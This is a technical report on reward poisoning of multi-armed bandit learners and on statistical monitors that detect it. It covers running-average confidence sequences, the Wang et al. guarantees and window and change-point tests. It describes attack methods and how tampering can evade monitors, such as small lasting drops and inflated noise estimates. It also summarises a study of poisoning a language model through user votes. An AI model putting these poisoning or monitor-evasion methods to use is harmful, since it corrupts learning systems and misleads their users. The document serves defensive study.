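# Detecting manipulated rewards in bandit learning: stationarity tests and comparisons of old and new averages

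## Bandit learners, tampered rewards and what a detector is asked to do

In machine learning and statistics, a multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a program must choose repeatedly from a fixed set of actions with unknown payoffs. Each choice yields a numerical reward for that action and no information about the others. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of slot machines has the same problem. Researchers call each action an arm and each choice of it a pull. Companies use bandit algorithms to pick news articles, advertisements and search results, and statisticians have studied them as a way to assign patients to treatments in clinical trials.

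A bandit learner relies entirely on its past rewards, so anyone who can alter those rewards can steer it. Reward poisoning means altering a learner's rewards, or inserting false ones, to change what it chooses. The learner's main statistical defence relies on the assumption, which most bandit algorithms already make, that each arm's rewards are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If somebody begins tampering partway through, an arm's newer rewards may follow a different distribution from its older ones, and a test can look for that change.

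### How a bandit learner chooses

Suppose a news site has $K$ articles and one prominent slot on its front page. The site shows each visitor one article there and records a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Each article is an arm, and its mean reward $\mu_i$ is the share of visitors who would click on it. The site does not know these means, and it never finds out whether a visitor would have clicked on an article it did not show.

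Rewards that are independent draws from one unchanging distribution are called stationary. Under that assumption one arm (or several tied ones) has the highest mean, $\mu^*$, and the ideal policy would pull it every time. Regret is the true reward that the learner loses by doing anything else. Writing $N_i(T)$ for the number of times the learner has pulled arm $i$ in the first $T$ rounds, the expected regret is

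$$R_T = \mu^* T - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mu_i \, \mathbb{E}[N_i(T)].$$

Always showing the article with the best average so far is a poor policy. If the best article has an unlucky start, its average is low, the site stops showing it, and no new clicks can correct the mistake. A learner therefore has to use some pulls to explore, and the well-known bandit rules differ mostly in when and how much they explore.

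Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed two simple rules that later work on tampering took as its standard victims. The first is UCB1, where the letters stand for "upper confidence bound". After pulling each arm once, the learner always pulls the arm with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's running average (the mean of all rewards observed from it so far), $N_i$ is its number of pulls and $t$ counts all pulls. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the learner pulls the arm and creeps upward while the arm sits idle, so even an arm with a bad average gets another try eventually. For rewards between 0 and 1, Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1 pulls an arm whose mean falls short of the best by $\Delta_i$ at most $8 \ln T / \Delta_i^2$ times on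 average, plus a small constant. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of $T$, and Lai and Robbins had already shown in 1985 that no policy can beat logarithmic growth in general.

Papers on reward poisoning mostly use a version of the rule that allows unbounded rewards. They assume the noise is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They also replace the bonus with $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t / N_i}$, though some still call the result UCB1.

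The other rule, epsilon-greedy, explores by lot:

$$I_t = \begin{cases} \text{an arm picked uniformly at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon_t, \\ \arg\max_i \hat\mu_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $I_t$ is the arm that the learner pulls in round $t$. A constant $\varepsilon$ wastes a fixed share of all pulls for ever, so regret grows in proportion to $T$. Letting $\varepsilon_t$ fall like $1/t$ brings it back to logarithmic growth, provided that the designer chooses the constant well.

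Both rules use rewards only through the running averages, so anyone who controls those averages controls what the learner does, apart from the exploration that the rule forces.

### Altering the rewards

The usual formal model of tampering comes from Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*. An attacker sits between the world and the learner. In round $t$ the learner pulls an arm, the world generates the true reward $r_t^0$, and the attacker, who sees both, passes on

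$$r_t = r_t^0 - \alpha_t.$$

The learner receives only $r_t$. A positive $\alpha_t$ lowers the reward, and $\alpha_t = 0$ leaves it unchanged. The model is plausible for a large web service, because such services often log the choice in one place, collect the click in another and join the two later, so an intruder can reach the data at several points.

The attacker wants the learner to prefer a particular inferior arm, the target arm. The attack cost is the total size of the alterations, $\sum_t |\alpha_t|$. An attack succeeds if the learner pulls the target arm $T - o(T)$ times, so that the combined share of pulls going to the other arms shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. An efficient attack must also have a cost that grows more slowly than $T$.

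Jun and colleagues proved that an attacker can achieve both goals at once. Against epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon_t$ proportional to $1/t$, and against the UCB rule with the $3\sigma$ bonus, an attacker who does not know the arms' true means can, with high probability, make the learner pull the target arm in nearly all $T$ rounds, while the total change to the rewards grows only like $\log T$. Increasing $T$ from ten thousand to a hundred million doubles $\log T$.

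The attack needs little tampering because the learner explores efficiently. The attacker leaves the target arm alone and lowers the rewards of the others. Once those arms look worse than the target, a learner with logarithmic regret visits them only about $\log T$ times, and the attacker has to alter rewards only on those visits. A learner that explored more than necessary would require more tampering. If the attacker raised the target's rewards instead, it would have to alter them on almost every round, so the total tampering would grow in proportion to $T$.

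In simulations with two arms whose means differed by 0.1, with noise of 0.1, an epsilon-greedy learner pulled the inferior arm 6 times in 10,000 rounds without the attack and 9,994 times under it. Random exploration roughly accounts for the six remaining pulls of the better arm, since exploration probabilities of $1/t$ add up to a little under ten over 10,000 rounds and half of those pulls fall on each arm. Over ten million rounds, a UCB learner pulled the inferior arm 156 times without the attack and in all but two rounds under it. These are toy problems, and the proofs allow the attacker to alter rewards by any amount, which would not work on a site that records only clicks or star ratings. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that limit.

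Liu and Shroff's *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) removed the attacker's need to know the learner's algorithm. Its attack succeeds against any learner whose regret grows logarithmically, and the total change it makes to the rewards also grows logarithmically. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025), Zeng, He and colleagues argued that nobody can overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers round after round. They obtained similar results for an attacker who can only insert a limited number of fake records with permissible values.

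Users can tamper with language models in the same way through their feedback. Some developers periodically retrain their models on users' upvotes and downvotes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a malicious user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers. When such votes made up 10% of 2,000 training examples, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the variant, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge benchmark barely changed. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

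The evidence is limited because the main experiments used only one open-weight model, with seven billion parameters. False facts were also much harder to plant in free-form answers, appearing in only 16% of them in a preliminary run with half of 10,000 examples poisoned. Insecure code was easier to plant and appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers at the 10% poisoning level. A language model is also not a bandit, and it keeps no running average for each arm that a test could examine. But like a bandit, it treats feedback as genuine because it arrived through the normal channel.

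### Detection as a hypothesis test

One response is to build learners that tolerate corrupted rewards, for instance by exploring more than clean data would require. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, object that such robustness increases regret. In the best-known design, by Lykouris and colleagues in 2018, regret grows in proportion to the amount of corruption. The guarantees also assume a weaker attacker who, as Liu and Shroff note, must choose the alterations for every arm before the learner picks one. The attacker in the model above sees which arm the learner pulls before altering the reward.

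Detection adds a monitor without changing the learner's rule. After each pull, the monitor either raises an alarm or lets the learner continue. Wang and colleagues, whose monitor compares an arm's running averages at different times, treat detection as a hypothesis test repeated every round. The null hypothesis is that no attack has happened so far, and the alternative is that one has.

We cannot test the null hypothesis of no attack directly from rewards alone. We can test a claim about their distribution, so the working null hypothesis is that each arm's observed rewards are stationary. This assumes that rewards are stationary when nobody tampers with them. On a news site they may well not be, because readers tire of an article by the afternoon. The bandit model excludes such changes, and every false alarm guarantee below depends on that assumption.

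Three quantities describe how good a monitor is.

A false alarm is one raised when the rewards are stationary and untampered, and researchers measure the false alarm rate in two ways that are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues use the probability that the monitor raises any alarm during the whole run, and keep it below a chosen $\delta$ for all arms and rounds together. Statisticians who work on change detection more often use the average run length, which the survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) uses the reciprocal of that number as the false alarm rate, so an average run length of 10,000 means one false alarm per 10,000 observations in the long run.

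Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm is a much stricter standard than requiring a long average run length. A monitor with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm has an infinite average run length, because there is at least a 95% chance that it never raises one. A monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that the stricter standard often brings a longer delay before true alarms.

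Repeated testing makes either standard hard to meet. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. If a learner ran 100 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. Successive tests on one growing record share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it still rises with the number of rounds. A monitor that checks after every pull therefore needs wider margins than a test run once.

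Power is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm when tampering has occurred. A false alarm is a type I error and a missed attack is a type II error, so power is one minus the probability of a type II error. A monitor's power depends on the size of the alterations, when they start, and how many times the arm is pulled before and after that point, so a claim that a test is powerful means little without those details.

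Detection delay is the number of tampered pulls before the alarm. If tampering begins partway through, the delay runs from the arm's change point, the moment its reward distribution changes. Counting pulls of the affected arm rather than rounds matters because ten pulls may take ten rounds or several thousand. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* gives two standard ways to summarise the delay as one number. Lorden's criterion takes the worst case over both the time of the change and the data before it, while Pollak's averages over the earlier data. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* calls Lorden's criterion pessimistic. That is fair when the change comes at an arbitrary moment, as when a machine part wears out, but the worst case seems more realistic when an attacker can watch the learner's data and wait for a convenient moment to start tampering.

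A monitor cannot improve all of these at once. Most tests compute a measure of disagreement and sound an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but more tampered pulls then occur before the alarm sounds, and weak tampering may never trigger it.

### Two cases

This report compares the tests on a small example in which a learner has two arms. Arm A has a true mean of 0.8 and arm B, the target arm, has a true mean of 0.5. The noise on both is normal with $\sigma = 0.1$. The learner knows $\sigma$ but neither mean, and it accepts a 0.05 probability of raising any false alarm on either arm during the whole run.

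Without tampering, the rule with the $3\sigma$ bonus would soon choose A in almost every round. B's average plus its bonus exceeds 0.8 only while B has had fewer than about $\ln t$ pulls, so B would get roughly nine pulls in the first 10,000 rounds.

In case 1 the attacker leaves A's first 100 pulls alone and lowers every later reward from A by 0.5. In case 2 the attacker lowers A's rewards by 0.5 from the first pull. The attacker never changes B's rewards in either case. Because the reduction is larger than A's lead of 0.3, the mean of A's tampered rewards, 0.3, is below B's.

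Both attacks turn the learner towards B, at very different prices. In case 1 the attacker has to work against 100 good rewards that the learner has already recorded. After $m$ tampered pulls, A's running average is about

$$\frac{100 \times 0.8 + m \times 0.3}{100 + m},$$

and it comes down to 0.5 only at $m = 150$, by which time the alterations total 75. Exploration adds somewhat to that. In case 2 A looks bad from the start, the learner returns to it only about twenty times in 10,000 rounds, and the alterations total about 10.

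Anyone who knew A's true mean would spot either attack almost immediately, because a reward of 0.3 is five standard deviations below 0.8. But the learner has only the sequence of rewards that the attacker let through.

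## Testing whether an arm's running averages agree

Those rewards can still be inconsistent with one another. In case 1, arm A's running average is close to 0.80 after the 100 clean pulls and falls to about 0.70 after 26 tampered pulls. With noise of 0.1, an average of so many rewards would hardly ever move that far by chance. Wang and colleagues proposed a test in 2024 that checks every arm for such movements after every pull.

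### Homogeneity tests for rainfall records

The idea comes from hydrology. A rainfall record is homogeneous if nothing artificial has changed the measurements. Moving a gauge or replacing an instrument can shift the mean of later measurements, and hydrologists want to find such breaks before they use the record in a model. *Some methods for testing the homogeneity of rainfall records* (Buishand, 1982) examined five tests for a shift in the mean at an unknown date and tried them on 30-year records from the Netherlands.

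The tests add up deviations from the mean. For annual totals $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ with average $\bar Y$ and sample standard deviation $s_Y$, Leander and Buishand, in *Rainfall Generator for the Meuse Basin*, give the sums and one of the statistics built on them as

$$S_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{Y_i - \bar Y}{s_Y}, \qquad Q = \max_k |S_k|.$$

If the mean never changes, $S_k$ fluctuates around zero. If the later years are drier than the earlier ones, the early deviations are mostly positive, so $S_k$ peaks near the date of the change. For the years 1928 to 1998, Leander and Buishand treat a $Q$ above 1.53 as significant at the 1% level. The French station at Charleville had a $Q$ of 1.66, with the peak in 1941. Its measurements had moved to another site in about 1940.

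Such breaks are common in data that nobody has tampered with. Leander and Buishand found only six of the 18 records available for that period to be homogeneous. They had already subtracted the average of the other stations from each record, so that a dry decade across the whole region would not count as a fault at one gauge. An earlier study by Buishand, *The analysis of homogeneity of long-term rainfall records in the Netherlands*, also found strong evidence of inhomogeneity in 24 records averaging 100 years.

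Wang and colleagues kept the hydrologists' null hypothesis but replaced the statistic. Their test uses intervals wide enough to hold at every sample size at once, because a bandit monitor tests a growing record after every pull, whereas a hydrologist tests a finished record once. It also assumes the noise level $\sigma$ is known, whereas hydrologists estimate the standard deviation from the record.

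### The alarm rule

Let $N$ be the number of arms and $\hat\mu_{i,n}$ the running average of arm $i$ after $n$ pulls of it. The test puts an interval around every running average,

$$\big(\hat\mu_{i,n} - \beta(n),\ \hat\mu_{i,n} + \beta(n)\big), \qquad \beta(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} \log \frac{\pi^2 N n^2}{3\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ is the false alarm probability that the learner will accept for the whole run. If an arm's rewards are stationary, its true mean should lie inside all of these intervals. The learner doesn't know the true mean, but it can check whether any number at all lies inside all of them. The monitor raises an alarm when, for some arm, no such number exists.

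This test takes little computation. Intervals on a line share a point exactly when the highest of their lower ends is below the lowest of their upper ends, so the monitor has to store only those two numbers for each arm. It also follows that the alarm sounds when any two running averages of the same arm, taken after $n$ and $n'$ pulls, differ by at least $\beta(n) + \beta(n')$.

With two arms, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius $\beta(n)$ is 0.312 after one pull, 0.138 after ten, 0.053 after a hundred and 0.019 after a thousand.

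Statisticians call a series of intervals like this a confidence sequence. With a stated probability, the intervals at every sample size all contain the true mean. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) credits Darling and Robbins with observing in 1967 that, if the mean is fixed, one can intersect all the intervals so far without losing the guarantee. The intersection can become empty, which *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) treats as a practical nuisance because an empty interval is useless as an estimate. A monitor can take an empty intersection as a sign that the mean has changed, because with a fixed mean it happens with probability less than the chosen error level.

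### Why false alarms are rare

The proof adds up the chances that each interval misses the true mean. For the average of $n$ independent $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian rewards with mean $\mu_i$,

$$P\big(|\hat\mu_{i,n} - \mu_i| \ge x\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{n x^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Setting $x = \beta(n)$ cancels the $\sigma^2$ and the $n$ in front of the logarithm and leaves

$$P\big(|\hat\mu_{i,n} - \mu_i| \ge \beta(n)\big) \le \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 N n^2}.$$

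The sum of $1/n^2$ over all $n$ is $\pi^2/6$, so one arm contributes at most $\delta/N$ however long the run is, and all $N$ arms together contribute at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, every interval contains its arm's true mean. The intersection of each arm's intervals also contains that mean, so the monitor raises no alarm.

The $n^2$ inside the logarithm makes the sum finite. If every interval had the same fixed chance of missing, the total would grow without limit. The $n^2$ also makes the intervals wider. After 100 pulls, $\beta(n)$ is 5.3 standard errors, compared with about two for an ordinary 95% interval computed once.

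The guarantee holds for UCB1, epsilon-greedy or any other rule for choosing arms, even though a learner's choices depend on its earlier rewards. Each arm's rewards can be treated as a list drawn up before the run. The learner's choices determine only how far down each list it gets, and the bound covers the whole list.

The appendix by Wang and colleagues omits the factor of 2 from the tail bound, and without it the bound fails for some sub-Gaussian rewards. For example, a reward of $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability has $\sigma = 1$ and always lies one unit from its mean, but the printed bound limits the probability of that event to at most 61%. The error is harmless here because the constant in $\beta(n)$ is already large enough to cover the missing factor.

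The actual false alarm rate can be far below $\delta$. In the two-arm example with normal noise, the exact tail probabilities add up to a little over 0.5%, about a tenth of the allowed 5%. A test this cautious takes longer to detect real manipulation.

### Case 1

Ignoring noise, $m$ tampered pulls after the 100 clean ones lower A's running average from 0.8 by $0.5\,m/(100+m)$. Of all the earlier averages, the one after exactly 100 pulls has the interval with the highest lower end, at $0.8 - \beta(100) = 0.747$. The alarm comes when the newest interval lies wholly below that, which requires

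$$0.5\,\frac{m}{100+m} \ \ge\ \beta(100) + \beta(100+m).$$

At $m = 25$, the left side is 0.1000 and the right side is 0.1013. At $m = 26$, they are 0.1032 and 0.1011, so the test raises an alarm at the 26th tampered pull. Noise would typically shift the alarm by a pull or two.

By then the alterations total 13 and A's average is 0.697. That is still well above B's 0.5, so the learner chooses A in nearly every round, and the 26 pulls take only slightly more than 26 rounds. The monitor detects this attack well before the 150th tampered pull, when A's average would reach B's.

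The hundred clean pulls make this possible, because they fix A's average within a narrow interval that later averages must overlap. Suppose instead that the attacker lowers every reward after the first by a constant $d$. The first interval reaches down to $0.8 - \beta(1)$, so it contains the new mean $0.8 - d$ if $d$ is smaller than $\beta(1)$. In that case, the running average after $n$ pulls is above the new mean by $d/n$, which is less than $\beta(n)$ because $\beta(n)$ shrinks more slowly than $1/n$. The new mean therefore lies inside every interval, and without noise the alarm never sounds.

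In the example, $\beta(1)$ is 0.312 and A's lead over B is 0.3. A single clean pull doesn't protect A, because a lasting drop of 0.31 puts its mean just below B's without triggering the test. The same reasoning with $n_0$ clean pulls gives a threshold of $\beta(n_0)$. Ten clean pulls lower it to 0.138, less than half of A's lead.

### The guarantee against successful attacks

Wang and colleagues turned this limit on movement into a theorem about UCB1 with the $3\sigma$ bonus. Call the first arm that the learner pulls arm 1, write $r_1$ for the reward the learner observes from it, and let $\mu_B$ be the true mean of the target arm. Define the margin

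$$G = r_1 - \beta(1) - \mu_B.$$

If $G$ is positive and no alarm has sounded in $T$ rounds, then with probability at least $1 - 1/T^3$ the learner has pulled the target arm at most

$$\max\left\{ \frac{3\,C(T)}{G},\ \ \frac{81\,\sigma^2 \log T}{G^2},\ \ \left(\frac{\pi^2 N}{3\delta}\right)^{2/5} \right\}$$

times, where $C(T)$ is the attack cost. This is their Lemma 3.

The proof assumes that the monitor has raised no alarm, so arm 1's intervals still overlap. The arm's running average after $n$ pulls then stays above $r_1 - \beta(1) - \beta(n)$. UCB1 adds a bonus of $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t / n}$ to that average to get the arm's score. Once the round number $t$ exceeds the third term in the maximum (about 13 rounds with ten arms and $\delta = 0.05$), the bonus is larger than $\beta(n)$, so arm 1's score stays above $r_1 - \beta(1)$.

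From then on, the learner pulls the target only if the target's score exceeds $r_1 - \beta(1)$, which is $G$ above the target's true mean. The proof divides $G$ into thirds, because at least one of three contributions to the score must reach $G/3$. The attacker could raise the target's average by $G/3$, but over $N_B$ pulls of the target this requires changing the rewards by a total of at least $N_B G/3$, which gives the first term. The target's uncertainty bonus could exceed $G/3$, but only while the learner has pulled the target fewer than $81\sigma^2 \log T / G^2$ times, which gives the second term. Finally, the target's genuine rewards could average $G/3$ above their mean. Once the learner has pulled the target that many times, the probability of this in any one round is at most $T^{-9/2}$, and the sum over all rounds is less than $1/T^3$.

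Suppose there are ten arms, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 rounds, and the first reward exceeds the target's mean by 0.72, which is $2\beta(1)$. The first term is then about 8.3 times the attack cost, and the second is about 57 pulls. An attacker who wants the target pulled in nearly every round must either trigger the alarm or incur an attack cost proportional to $T$.

Corollary 1 restates this as a detection probability. Suppose that, for all large enough $T$, an attack succeeds at a cost that grows more slowly than $T$ with probability at least $1 - q$. Then for any fixed $\Delta_0 > 0$ and large enough $T$,

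$$P(\text{alarm}) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{q}{1 - 1/T^3} - P\big(r_1 \le \mu_B + \beta(1) + \Delta_0\big).$$

The first subtraction is small for any reliable attack. The second is the chance that the first reward is too close to the target's mean for the lemma to apply. Neglecting $q$ and the small constant $\Delta_0$, Wang and colleagues show that the alarm probability is at least about $1 - p$ when the true means of arm 1 and the target differ by more than

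$$\beta(1) + \sqrt{2\sigma^2 \log(1/p)}.$$

For 95% detection with ten arms and $\sigma = 0.1$, that comes to about 0.61, or six times the noise.

In the two-arm example, A's expected first reward is 0.3 above B's mean and $\beta(1)$ is 0.312, so the lemma usually either doesn't apply or leaves a tiny margin, even though the test easily detects case 1. The lemma covers an attacker who starts at the second pull. If the attacker waits until after the hundredth pull, the same argument works if we replace $r_1$ with A's average after 100 pulls and $\beta(1)$ with $\beta(100)$, and the margin increases to 0.247.

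The calculation of the required gap also assumes that the first reward is genuine. In case 2, the attacker lowers that reward too, so the learner observes about 0.3 from A, which is below B's mean, and the corollary gives no guarantee.

Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for epsilon-greedy when the exploration probability falls in proportion to $1/t$. Under the same condition on the first reward, and while no alarm sounds, the target arm gets its share of the random exploration pulls plus a number of pulls bounded in much the same way as before. The guarantee is weaker because its failure probability includes a term $1/\log T$, which is still 11% after 10,000 rounds and falls below 1% only when $T$ exceeds $e^{100}$.

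### The detection experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation against the 2018 attack by Jun and colleagues. They used 10 arms for 10,000 rounds and 30 arms for 20,000 rounds, with normal noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and repeated each experiment 20 times. They drew the arms' means from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and set ten different gaps between arm 1 and the target.

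They plot the detection rates without giving exact values, and report detection "with a high probability" and little difference between the two settings. Twenty repetitions are too few to estimate the rates precisely. Even if all 20 runs of an experiment ended in an alarm, the true detection rate could still be 86%, since a monitor with that rate would raise an alarm in all 20 runs about 5% of the time.

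The gap in the $i$-th of the ten instances is given as $\beta(1)/2^{4-i}$, which rises from $\beta(1)/8$ at $i = 1$ to $64\beta(1)$ at $i = 10$. With ten arms, $\beta(1)$ is 0.36, so the gaps range from 0.045 to about 23, or from less than half the noise to 230 times the noise. Six of the ten are at least $2\beta(1)$ and meet the condition for 95% detection. With the larger gaps, a single pull of each arm shows which is better, so the bandit problem is nearly trivial. Unless the exponent is a misprint, more than half of the instances test detection where it is easiest.

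The results for small gaps also don't isolate the effect of a small gap, because other arms may be far above the target even when arm 1 is nearly level with it. Two means drawn at random from the same distribution as the other arms differ by 1.1 on average, eleven times the noise. The attacker has to push all of these higher arms down, and an alarm on any of them counts as a detection. Wang and colleagues use these other arms to explain why the number of arms made so little difference.

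The timing of the alarms is consistent with this. Wang and colleagues report in their appendix that, in attacks on UCB1, most alarms came just after the learner had played each arm once. With ten arms, an alarm at an arm's second pull requires a second reward about 1.3 below the first, or thirteen times the noise. Their baseline attack makes such large changes because Jun and colleagues designed it to keep the total change to the rewards small, without considering a monitor.

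With epsilon-greedy, the alarms were more scattered, though most still came early. The learner in those runs was unusual because its exploration constant of 500 made it choose arms at random throughout the first 5,000 of 10,000 rounds with ten arms, and the first 15,000 of 20,000 with thirty. That constant also makes the theoretical bound on target pulls far larger than the number of rounds, so the epsilon-greedy simulations don't test the theorem.

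A second experiment counted how often the learner pulled the target arm under attack, for gaps of half, one and two times $\beta(1)$. The count stayed low under the baseline attack, but Wang and colleagues stopped counting once the alarm went off. The low count therefore shows that the alarm came early, but not what the learner would have done afterwards.

Click rewards illustrate the problem of large gaps. If rewards are known only to lie between 0 and 1, the learner must use $\sigma = 0.5$, and with two arms $\beta(1)$ is then 1.56. No reward can exceed the target's mean by that much, so Lemma 3 never applies. The test can still work, but only after a very long clean history. If an article's click rate falls from 5% to 2%, the drop of 0.03 can trigger an alarm only after about 13,000 clean pulls. Intervals fitted to the smaller spread of rare clicks would do better, since a 5% click rate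 has a standard deviation of only 0.22.

No independent replication of these experiments appears to have been published. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues described attacks that respect the limits of real ratings and clicks. They did not model the risk of detection, and they left anomaly detection and auditing individual arms to future work.

### Unknown noise and old data

The test requires $\sigma$ in advance, and assuming too low a value causes false alarms, while too high a value delays detection. Suppose the learner in the example assumes 0.1 and the true noise is 0.15. The first reward from each arm then has a 3.7% chance of being more than $\beta(1)$ from the arm's true mean. As later averages settle on that mean, each such outlier causes a false alarm if the run is long enough. With two arms, first rewards alone bring the false alarm probability to 7%, above the guaranteed limit of 5%.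 If the learner assumes 0.2 when the true value is 0.1, all the intervals double in width and the alarm in case 1 comes at the 63rd tampered pull instead of the 26th.

The monitor can estimate $\sigma$ from the rewards instead, but tampering can inflate the estimate. At the 26th tampered pull in case 1, the sample standard deviation of all A's rewards is about 0.23, because the drop in the rewards adds to their spread. A monitor that kept recomputing its intervals from that estimate would not raise an alarm until about the 100th tampered pull.

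A better estimate of the noise could come from the von Neumann ratio, one of the older tests in the rainfall literature. It compares the sample variance with the squared differences between successive values, and Leander and Buishand note that a shift in the mean inflates the variance while barely affecting those differences. Estimating the noise in case 1 from half the average squared difference would give about 0.105. Because $\sigma$ would still be estimated rather than known, the proof of the false alarm bound would have to allow for the estimate's error.

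Old data cause a different problem because a running average gives every past reward the same weight. The longer the clean history, the less each new reward moves the average. The following figures are for the two-arm example, ignoring noise. In the last two columns, the attacker lowers A's rewards by 0.5, as in case 1.

| Clean pulls of A before tampering | Smallest lasting drop that can trigger an alarm | Tampered pulls until the alarm | Tampered pulls until A's average reaches B's |
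|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.312 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.138 | 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.053 | 26 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 83 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 279 | 15,000 |

A longer history lets the test find smaller drops but makes it slower to find large ones. After 10,000 clean pulls, the test needs 279 tampered rewards to raise an alarm, although the first is already five standard deviations below A's average. The delay does little damage to a learner that ranks arms by their running averages, because with that much history the attacker would need 15,000 tampered pulls to reverse the ranking. The delay matters more if the learner favours recent rewards, or if somebody else relies on the rewards and needs to know quickly that they are false.

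In the top row, by contrast, tampering starts after one clean pull, and A's average falls to B's level by the second tampered pull. The learner therefore starts to avoid A before making most of the ten pulls needed for an alarm.

Tests can avoid dilution by separating recent rewards from older ones. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) starts a new confidence sequence at every observation, so some sequences contain only recent data. Window and change-point tests compare recent rewards with older ones directly. After 10,000 clean pulls, the average of the newest five tampered rewards would already be eleven standard errors below A's old average.

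## Comparing old and new averages with windows and change-point tests

A direct comparison keeps an arm's older and newer rewards apart. The monitor splits the arm's record in two, averages each part, and asks whether the two averages differ by more than noise allows. If the older part holds $s$ rewards, the newer part holds $m$, and nothing has changed, the difference between the averages has mean zero and a standard error of

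$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{s} + \frac{1}{m}}.$$

In case 1, the first tampered reward is 0.5 below the average of the 100 clean ones. The standard error is 0.1005, so the gap is 4.98 standard errors. After two tampered pulls, the gap is 7.0 standard errors.

### The cost of not knowing where to split

If the time when tampering might begin were known, the monitor would need only one comparison, and a gap of 4.98 standard errors would be convincing evidence of a change. Because that time is unknown, the monitor has to test every possible split between old and new rewards after each pull. By the 101st pull it has made 5,050 comparisons, and its threshold has to account for all of them.

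A simple way is to give each comparison its own small share of the permitted false alarm probability $\delta$. With $N$ arms and $n = s + m$ pulls of the arm so far, the monitor raises an alarm when, for some split,

$$|\hat\mu_{\text{old}} - \hat\mu_{\text{new}}| \ \ge\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{s}+\frac{1}{m}}\ \sqrt{2\ln\frac{\pi^2 N n^2 (n-1)}{3\delta}}.$$

The factor $n-1$ pays for the possible splits after $n$ pulls, and $n^2$ has the same role as in the running-average test.

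In case 1, the second square root is 6.12 at the 101st pull. The first tampered reward doesn't reach this threshold, but the second does and triggers the alarm. The threshold is higher than necessary because neighbouring splits share nearly all their data and tend to produce errors together. A sharper bound, described below with the likelihood ratio scan, lowers it to about 4.86 standard errors, which the first tampered reward would exceed without noise. With noise, the chance of an alarm at that first reward is only slightly above 50%, but it rises to 98% by the second tampered pull.

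The running-average test needed 26 tampered pulls because old rewards dilute the new ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) analyses a test of this type, which signals a change when the intervals in a single confidence sequence no longer have any value in common. The test's delay grows in proportion to the length of the clean history when that history is short, and roughly with the square root of its length when it is long.

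The square root follows from the alarm rule. With a long clean history, both intervals have a radius of about $c/\sqrt{s}$ for some slowly growing $c$, and a drop of $d$ moves the running average by about $d\,m/s$. The alarm therefore requires $d\,m/s \ge 2c/\sqrt{s}$, which gives $m \approx 2c\sqrt{s}/d$. In a direct comparison, a longer history makes the old average more precise and leaves the new one alone. The number of tampered pulls needed settles near $c^2/d^2$ and grows only through the logarithm in $c$. For a drop of 0.5 in the two-arm example, ignoring noise and using the simple allowance above, the delays are:

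| Clean pulls of A before tampering | Delay with running averages | Delay with a direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 26 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 279 | 3 |

Researchers have built several such comparisons into bandit learners. Most of this work assumes that rewards are piecewise stationary, meaning that their distribution stays the same between occasional jumps.

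### Two half-windows: M-UCB

The simplest version uses only an arm's newest rewards. Cao, Wen and colleagues (2019) combined it with UCB1 in *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* and called the result M-UCB, for "monitored UCB".

The detector takes the last $w$ rewards $Y_1, \dots, Y_w$ of the arm that the learner has just pulled, where $w$ is even, and raises an alarm if

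$$\left|\sum_{i=w/2+1}^{w} Y_i - \sum_{i=1}^{w/2} Y_i\right| > b.$$

The test makes no check until the arm has $w$ rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, Cao and colleagues set $b = \sqrt{w \ln(2KT^2)/2}$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of bounded independent values, each check then has a false alarm probability of at most $1/(KT^2)$, so the total for the run is below $1/T$.

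The window length depends on the smallest change $d$ that the designer wants to find:

$$w \approx \frac{4}{d^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(2KT^2)} + \sqrt{\ln(2T)}\right)^2.$$

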